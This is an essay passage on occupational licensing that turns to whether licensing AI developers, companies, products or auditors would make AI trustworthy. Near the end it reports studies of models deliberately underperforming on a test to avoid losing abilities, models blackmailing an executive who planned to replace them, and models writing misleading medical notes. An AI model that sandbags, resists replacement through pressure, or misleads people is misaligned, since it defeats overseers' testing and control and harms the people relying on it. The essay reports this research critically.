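The rule's defenders could reasonably object that a good career doesn't prove an accountant is good for the public. Audit firms may promote people whom clients like, and some clients like an auditor who doesn't ask awkward questions. Such an auditor could score as well as an honest one on Barrios's measures. Accountants in a smaller profession may also earn more and so have more to lose by cheating. But a fifth year of general courses is an expensive way to create that incentive, and state boards discipline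 CPAs so rarely that the threat of discipline would still be weak.

By 2025 firms were complaining of a shortage of accountants, and the profession changed its position on requiring the extra 30 credit hours. That January, Ohio passed a law letting candidates with a bachelor's degree qualify through two years of experience instead. The national association and the body that represents state accounting boards rewrote their model law that year to offer a similar choice. More than twenty states had passed such laws by the end of 2025, and others followed in 2026. Many of these laws also made it easier for accountants licensed elsewhere to practice, so that a CPA who qualified through experience in one state could work in others.

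The states still license accountants, and candidates still have to pass the exam. They can choose a fifth year of classes or replace it with a year of paid work under someone who can see how they behave. That work could teach good habits, though the auditors who shared answers to ethics exams at Ernst & Young also had experienced colleagues around them.

### Boards that expand their territory

In practice, licensing boards also decide what work an occupation covers. If a board broadens its definition, people who had been working legally need a license to continue, and license holders gain customers.

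Hair braiding is the best-known example of licensing that restricts entry. Many braiders learned the craft from relatives and use no chemicals, dyes or scissors, but several states required them to have a cosmetology license. Jestina Clayton, who learned to braid as a child in Sierra Leone, found that Utah required up to 2,000 hours of cosmetology training, very little of it relevant to her work. She sued with help from the Institute for Justice, and in 2012 a federal judge ruled that the state could not apply the requirement to her. More than 30 states now let braiders work without a license.

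Farronato and colleagues mention hair braiders and Vietnamese manicurists among the people whom licensing keeps from offering services that customers want. A dirty comb can spread lice or infection, but a state could address that risk with a short course and occasional inspections. Nearly all the remaining hours of required training do nothing for the client.

Elias Zarate faced a different obstacle when he tried to become a licensed barber in Tennessee. The state required barbers to have finished high school, and he hadn't. It required less schooling for cosmetologists, who also cut hair. Zarate sued, and in 2020 a state judge struck down the requirement. Nobody had shown that barbers without diplomas gave worse or more dangerous haircuts. When Tennessee's medical board found that doctors were prescribing improperly during the same period, it let most of them keep practicing.

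The most important legal case concerns teeth whitening in North Carolina. Dentists there began selling it in the 1990s. By about 2003, people who weren't dentists were offering it too, often in malls and salons and at lower prices. Dentists complained to the state's Board of Dental Examiners. Many of the complaints mentioned the low prices, but few mentioned harm to customers.

The board had eight members, six of whom had to be practicing dentists elected by the state's dentists. State law didn't say whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop offering it or selling whitening products. Some of the letters warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. The competitors left the market. The board sent the letters instead of asking a court to decide what the law meant or proposing a formal rule, which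 other state officials would have had to review.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged the board with illegally excluding competitors. The board replied that, as part of the state government, it was immune from federal antitrust law, as states generally are. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board, 6 to 3. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. This requires someone outside the occupation who can review the substance of the board's decisions and veto them.

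Justice Alito, in dissent, said the board was plainly a state agency and that its capture by dentists didn't change this. States had let practitioners run licensing boards since the nineteenth century, and he thought the ruling would leave them unsure how many practitioners a board could have. That was a fair prediction, because the ruling potentially affects most boards. Practitioners must by law hold a majority on about 85 percent of those Allensworth counted. Some states responded by having an official review boards' decisions, which helps only if the official is willing to overrule people who know far more about the work.

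The ruling did give excluded competitors a way to challenge licensing boards' rules. Teladoc, which offers medical consultations by telephone and video, used it to challenge the Texas rule that required doctors to meet patients in person first. A federal judge blocked the rule in 2015 while the case continued, and in 2017 the legislature changed the law. A patient whose doctor should have lost a license has no such remedy, because antitrust law can stop a board from keeping competitors out but gives it no reason to remove a dishonest practitioner.

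## Would licensing make AI developers and AI systems trustworthy?

Nobody in the United States needs a license to build an AI system that advises patients or screens job applicants. Even if licensing boards treated this work as engineering, the industrial exemption would exempt many of the people who do it. Some scholars want AI developers to qualify and answer for their work as doctors do. Others would license the companies or the AI systems.

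### Sharma's proposal

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes a detailed case for licensing AI engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. During the pandemic, for example, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose Covid-19 or predict how patients would fare. Researchers later examined 62 such models and judged none of them fit for clinical use. Many of the developers probably lacked the necessary expertise, but selling a barely tested product to desperate hospitals is also an ethical failure.

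Under the proposal, people who build commercial AI products would need a license, preferably a federal one. Academic researchers and open-source volunteers wouldn't need one, because they don't offer a service to the public. A licensing board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but compiling its data or testing it might not. The exemption for open-source work is hard to defend for the most capable models, since companies can build products on a volunteer's model.

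Applicants would need a degree that included safety, security and ethics, which very few AI programs now require. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, Sharma lets the board decide whether to also require an exam or work experience. Licensed engineers would then have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts drafted, tested and opened to public comment over six years.

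Tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, and could fine engineers or revoke their licenses. Injured people could also sue engineers for malpractice. Whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all the work behind it, much as a professional engineer is responsible for the drawings they seal.

Sharma expects all this to help engineers stand up to their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would make the care negligent. Similarly, an AI engineer could refuse to skip a safety test by citing the profession's rules, and the company would risk a lawsuit if it insisted. An engineer who quit could take the license to another employer or start a company.

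NSPE, the licensed engineers' society, would rather use the existing license, by putting a licensed professional engineer in responsible charge of AI work that could endanger the public. That would be quicker than creating a new profession, but an engineer who qualified by designing bridges may know nothing about training a language model. Massachusetts dealt with a similar problem by requiring engineers who approve gas projects to understand the particular company's system.

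### Is AI engineering enough like medicine?

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, compared medicine with AI development in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Doctors broadly share the aim of protecting their patients' health, and they owe a duty to each patient. AI developers work on everything from cancer screening to advertising, usually for a company whose interests can conflict with those of the people its product affects. Doctors have also had a long time to turn principles into routines. For example, they respect a patient's autonomy partly by explaining the risks of an operation and getting consent. Developers have no equally proven routine for making a system fair.

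Mittelstadt nevertheless suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He found it odd that governments license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgment. His two positions are compatible, because he also thought AI lacked medicine's ways of holding people to account. A license could supply one of those, though it couldn't supply proven methods so easily.

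Sharma has a good answer to the point about clients. Civil engineers also work for companies, but their code puts the safety of strangers first. AI engineers could owe the public the same duty, even if they never meet the people their products affect.

Sharma replies that medicine once lacked methods too. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students couldn't write, and surgeons who dropped an instrument picked it up and kept using it. Licensing, longer training and professional standards then improved care. But doctors were also learning about bacteria, which gave the new schools something useful to teach. A strict license in 1840 might mainly have guaranteed that doctors were skilled at ineffective treatments such as bloodletting. Midwife licensing saved lives because people already knew how to prevent infection.

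AI engineering has some knowledge of this kind. Sharma points out that people build models without understanding basic statistics, and that engineers already have ways to check data for bias and to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. A minimum standard built on these could have stopped some of the Covid tools. Standards for the most advanced models are harder to write, because nobody has a proven method for making them reliably do what their developers intend. A board can require engineers to test such a model and record the results, but it can't yet tell them what would make it safe.

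Sharma also wants courts to judge engineers by customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession accept. This would protect a careful engineer from a jury that blames every bad outcome on negligence. But if most experts on advanced models work for a few companies, those companies' practices are likely to become the custom, and an engineer who follows a dangerous practice will have a good defense.

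A written code doesn't necessarily change what engineers do, either. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas set at work. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. They answered no differently from those who hadn't seen it. A binding code with penalties might have more effect, and reading a code briefly isn't the same as years of training. But the result fits the evidence from accounting, where people who knew the rules cheated on tests about them.

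### Can engineers overrule their employers?

Company boards and executives usually decide what to build and when to release it. Sharma answers that boards and executives still depend on engineers to tell them what is feasible, just as a hospital's budget has to allow doctors to treat patients properly. That is true of decisions that require an engineer's approval, but executives can make many others, such as releasing a product a month early, without asking anyone who would hold a license.

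Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity. Months later, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was hacked, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack. A license might have given those employees more confidence to object, but the company could have ignored licensed engineers too. To stop a risky test, they would have needed a rule requiring their approval before it could go ahead.

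Even then, a large company could look for someone else to sign, as Thiokol did before the *Challenger* launch. Fewer people would agree to sign under Sharma's rule that the person who approves a product must answer for all the work behind it. The rule would also become harder to follow as AI systems wrote more of the code, because the engineer would have to check work that no colleague could explain.

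AI engineers are in some ways better placed to refuse than the engineers at Columbia Gas or BART were, because companies compete for them and would struggle to replace many at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The employees had this power without a license, but they used it to bring back a leader whom the board had accused of not being consistently candid, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company's future. Quebec's engineering firms had a similar problem, and the people in charge there held licenses themselves.

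Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance and regards this as a benefit to them. The insurance would also ensure money for victims. However, an engineer whose employer pays the insurer has less to fear from a lawsuit, so the main threat to the individual would be losing the license. Sharma admits that medical boards are short of money and often lenient, and proposes generous funding, public proceedings, boards with as many outsiders as practitioners, and possibly enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Research on medical boards supports increasing their funding more strongly than it supports adding outsiders.

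A licensing board would also receive few useful complaints from users. A user who gets bad advice from a chatbot can't tell whether an engineer skipped a test, and would rarely know the engineer's name. Most useful complaints would have to come from the engineer's colleagues, who may have signed confidentiality agreements and may own shares in the company. The board would therefore need the power to inspect company records without waiting for a complaint.

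### Would licensing favor large firms?

Sharma argues that licensing companies or products would strengthen the largest firms, because they can best afford to comply, while licensing individuals would help new firms. For example, a licensed engineer could leave Google and use the license to reassure investors. Sharma also considers much of the economic case against licensing poorly supported, and notes that even licensing's harshest critics accept it for some expert services.

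The evidence that licensing reduces the number of workers and raises their pay is fairly good, though the criticism is fair for some anecdotes about hair braiders. Both effects are harder on a small company. Suppose the license required an extra year of study that cost each engineer $150,000 in lost salary and $30,000 in tuition. A startup that reimbursed ten engineers would spend $1.8 million, more than a third of its money if it had raised $5 million. A giant company could easily absorb that expense. The startup could hire people who were already licensed, but it would be competing with the giant company for a smaller pool of engineers. A degree requirement would also exclude self-taught programmers, however skilled.

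A federal license would at least avoid the barriers that state licenses create for workers who move. Sharma also wants regulators to use antitrust law against boards that restrict entry unfairly, as they did against North Carolina's dental board. That helps after a board has written a bad rule, if someone has the time and money to challenge it.

### The failed software engineering license

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM decided in 1999 that it couldn't support licensing. Its leaders thought licensing was premature because the field had no agreed body of knowledge that would make software reliable, and they worried that a license would give the public false assurance. The ACM later withdrew from a joint project with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, partly because the project seemed to be leading toward licensing.

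Supporters of licensing continued their efforts, and in 2013 the national council of engineering boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the council last offered it in April 2019.

The lack of candidates is poor evidence that licensing can't work, because hardly anyone needed the license. The industrial exemption covered most programmers, and employers rarely asked for a license. If people could practice medicine without passing its exams, few might have taken those either. But the lack of candidates does show that employers and customers saw little value in the credential when they had a choice. It also suggests that NSPE's proposal would depend on ending the exemption for AI work, since most engineers who can work without a license do.

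The ACM's objection is now stronger for AI than for ordinary software. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whom Sharma discusses, has considered treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases but doubts that AI engineers have enough agreed standards. Sharma thinks the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession, which would then develop them. But experts can also write standards without a license, and a government can require companies to follow them. It seems more sensible to start with the few practices experts already agree on than to make thousands of people spend years learning methods that may soon be out of date.

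### Licensing companies or products instead

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain capability level and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety rules. Licensing would affect the people who decide when to release a product. Sharma notes that the companies most in favor of such rules may also benefit from them. If a safety assessment costs $2 million, a startup pays as much as Google does, though a government could exempt less capable systems.

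| Approach | Who has most to lose | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for engineers | The engineer | Staff have a reason to refuse | Unlicensed executives can still decide |
| License for companies | The company and its investors | It reaches the people in charge | A regulator may hesitate to close a large firm |
| License for products | The company, through lost sales | Regulators can test what people use | Tests can miss rare failures, and products change quickly |
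| Outside audit | The company's and auditor's reputations | Outsiders can examine internal records | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor |

Governments can license both organizations and individuals. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power plants and the operators in their control rooms. An operator can refuse a dangerous order, but the public doesn't have to depend on that, because inspectors can also shut the plant. Governments might similarly license AI companies and require a few named engineers at each to approve its riskiest decisions. That would cost much less than licensing everyone who trains a model.

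In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, it sets up a voluntary 30-day period before release for the most advanced models but rules out mandatory licenses, preclearance or permits. Congress could still require a license.

Smaller companies distrust even the voluntary system. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies took part when officials discussed how it would work, and that the tests that decide which models it covers may be classified. Smaller and open-source labs fear that customers will prefer large companies' models as "government-approved". That could happen without a license, but a mandatory license would probably make it worse.

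### The auditors due by December 31

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to outside audits instead. On September 29, 2026, they signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding", though Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed in December to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

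The accord sets no qualifications for these auditors and doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might help design a company's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favor accredited firms, but the accord does leave this gap. Another auditor makes a similar appeal in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. This is the lemons problem again, but here the customers are AI companies, which may prefer a cheap and lenient auditor.

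Evaluators have proposed some rules themselves. In September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter about outside researchers who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, AI companies could not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators would accept no payment tied to their findings and would have full control over what they write.

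These are sensible minimums, but an evaluator could meet them and still have a strong reason to please the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the Forum's more detailed standard for not covering recent employment at the company, pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI firms. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who used to work at the company, is funded by one of its investors and gets a generous job offer from the company during the evaluation. Even an evaluator without these ties may worry that the company won't invite them back after a harsh report.

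OpenAI has said more than the accord requires about who its assessors are and how they will work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four research organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four good choices and thinks the program plausibly meets OpenAI's promises under the accord. But Altman had earlier promised outside researchers the same access as employees, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Restricted access limits what even expert and honest assessors can report.

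A license for AI auditors would determine who may do the work and let a regulator punish misconduct, but it wouldn't make the auditors independent. The accountants who shared exam answers at Ernst & Young worked for one of the most closely regulated audit firms in the world. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, made them rotate the partner in charge every five years, and created the PCAOB to inspect their work. AI auditors could follow similar rules without a new license. A regulator could also choose the auditor and charge the company for the work, so that the auditor wouldn't lose its next contract for writing a critical report.

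Without rules of this kind, an audit may do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company that has caused an injury might cite a favorable audit report as proof that it was careful, even if the auditor never examined the feature that failed.

### When an AI system passes the exam

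If a license depends mainly on passing an exam, some AI systems could already qualify. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam and comfortably exceeded the passing mark on practice questions for the medical licensing exam. OpenAI put the bar score in the top tenth of candidates, while a later analysis by Eric Martínez put it at about average among people who pass. Newer models are far more capable.

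A person's good exam score is weak evidence of good conduct, possibly because conscientious people study harder. An AI system's score isn't even weak evidence of good conduct. It may show that the developers trained the system on a great deal of medical text, perhaps including old exam questions. Human candidates also have relevant experience that the exam doesn't test. For example, a new doctor has spent years working under people who would probably notice if the doctor lied to patients.

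An experiment by Shan Chen and colleagues (2025) shows that an AI system can have the right information and still mislead people. They asked several models to write a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because Tylenol had new side effects. The two are the same drug, and the models could identify them as such. The GPT models they tested wrote the misleading note every time, but refused far more often when the researchers reminded them to check the facts and allowed them to say no. Those models are now old, but the cause of the failure remains, because developers still train chatbots to be helpful and a helpful answer isn't always honest.

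Good answers on an exam may not lead to good advice in practice. Exam questions already include the facts that a doctor would have to ask a patient for. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used any other source they liked, such as a search engine. Some left out important symptoms, and others got a mixture of good and bad suggestions and chose the wrong one.

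Exams are also too short to find rare failures. Suppose an AI system gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. A 200-question exam would miss the problem 98 percent of the time. A doctor with the same failure rate who saw 20 patients a day would give dangerous advice about once every two years, while an AI system that held a million conversations a day would give it about 100 times a day.

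Developers can test an AI system far more than anyone can test a person. If a system gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, developers would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 realistic test conversations. They could also offer the system thousands of chances to lie or break a rule, which nobody could do with a medical student. But some models behave differently when they can tell what a test is for. In 2024, Apollo Research found that several models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Human candidates also behave their best during a test, but a licensing board can watch what doctors do over the following decades, while developers may replace an AI system within months.

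### Can a board punish software?

The bond argument depends on the license holder wanting to keep earning an income. An AI system has no salary, savings or retirement to protect, so losing a license would not hurt it financially. Developers can train it to avoid certain behavior, but that changes the system itself and doesn't require a license.

Threatening a model could even backfire. In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models from several companies in fictional offices where the models learned that someone planned to replace them. Many tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, so the results don't show how often models would do this in real use. But they suggest that a system that cared about keeping its license might hide its mistakes, as some people do, instead of correcting them.

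The threat can still deter the company that sells the system. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a medical chatbot and faces a six-month suspension if a board discovers that it concealed dangerous errors. With a 2 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $1 million. A company that cared only about money would take that risk rather than spend $5 million fixing the errors. If the chance of discovery were 20 percent, the expected loss would be $10 million, and fixing the errors would be cheaper.

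Withdrawing a license could protect the public from software more completely than from a person. A company can switch off every copy it runs on its own computers, while a disciplined doctor may find work in a prison or another state. But the company could release a slightly different version under a new name, and a board would have to decide whether the withdrawal covered it. If the developer has let people download the model, nobody can recall all the copies. A board that hesitates to remove a small town's only obstetrician might also find it hard to suspend a system that millions of patients use.

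### Licensing AI to treat patients

Some doctors and lawyers think clinical AI should have a license anyway. Eric Bressman and colleagues argued in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that regulators should treat autonomous clinical AI more like a new practitioner than a medical device. The system would have a defined scope of practice, work under supervision at first and face continued review. Their proposal borrows the parts of a medical career that reveal the most about conduct and relies much less on a single exam. The developer would have to answer for the system's errors.

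The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI systems prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and federal regulators had cleared the system. In January 2026, Utah began a narrower trial that lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The list leaves out opioids and other controlled substances, the drugs most likely to attract people like LaPaglia's customers. Utah waived some of its rules for the company under a program for testing new uses of AI, rather than giving the system a license.

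Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system works alone. That is closer supervision than many new doctors get for a single task, but it can't rule out uncommon errors. If the reviewers found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. Continued random checks would find such a problem sooner than patient complaints would. They would also guard against a system that approves renewals too readily, which a company that charges for renewals has some financial incentive to allow.

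Other states are more concerned about AI systems being falsely presented as licensed professionals. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice, and lets health licensing boards enforce the ban. In 2025, Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Illinois went further and prohibited AI therapy unless a licensed professional is responsible for it, with fines of up to $10,000.

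The California rule is easy to defend because a chatbot that calls itself a psychologist benefits from the trust people place in a license, including their belief that somebody can punish its holder. Oregon lost its fight over the word "engineer" because it tried to stop a man from describing himself truthfully in public debate, whereas a company that sells a fake psychologist is deceiving its customers. Boards' eagerness to pursue unlicensed outsiders could be useful against such companies.

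The Illinois ban is harder to judge, because it also protects therapists from a cheaper competitor. Some people who lose access to an AI therapist will find a human one, but others can't afford one or live where none are available. Those people may use a general chatbot instead, which can give much the same advice without calling it therapy.
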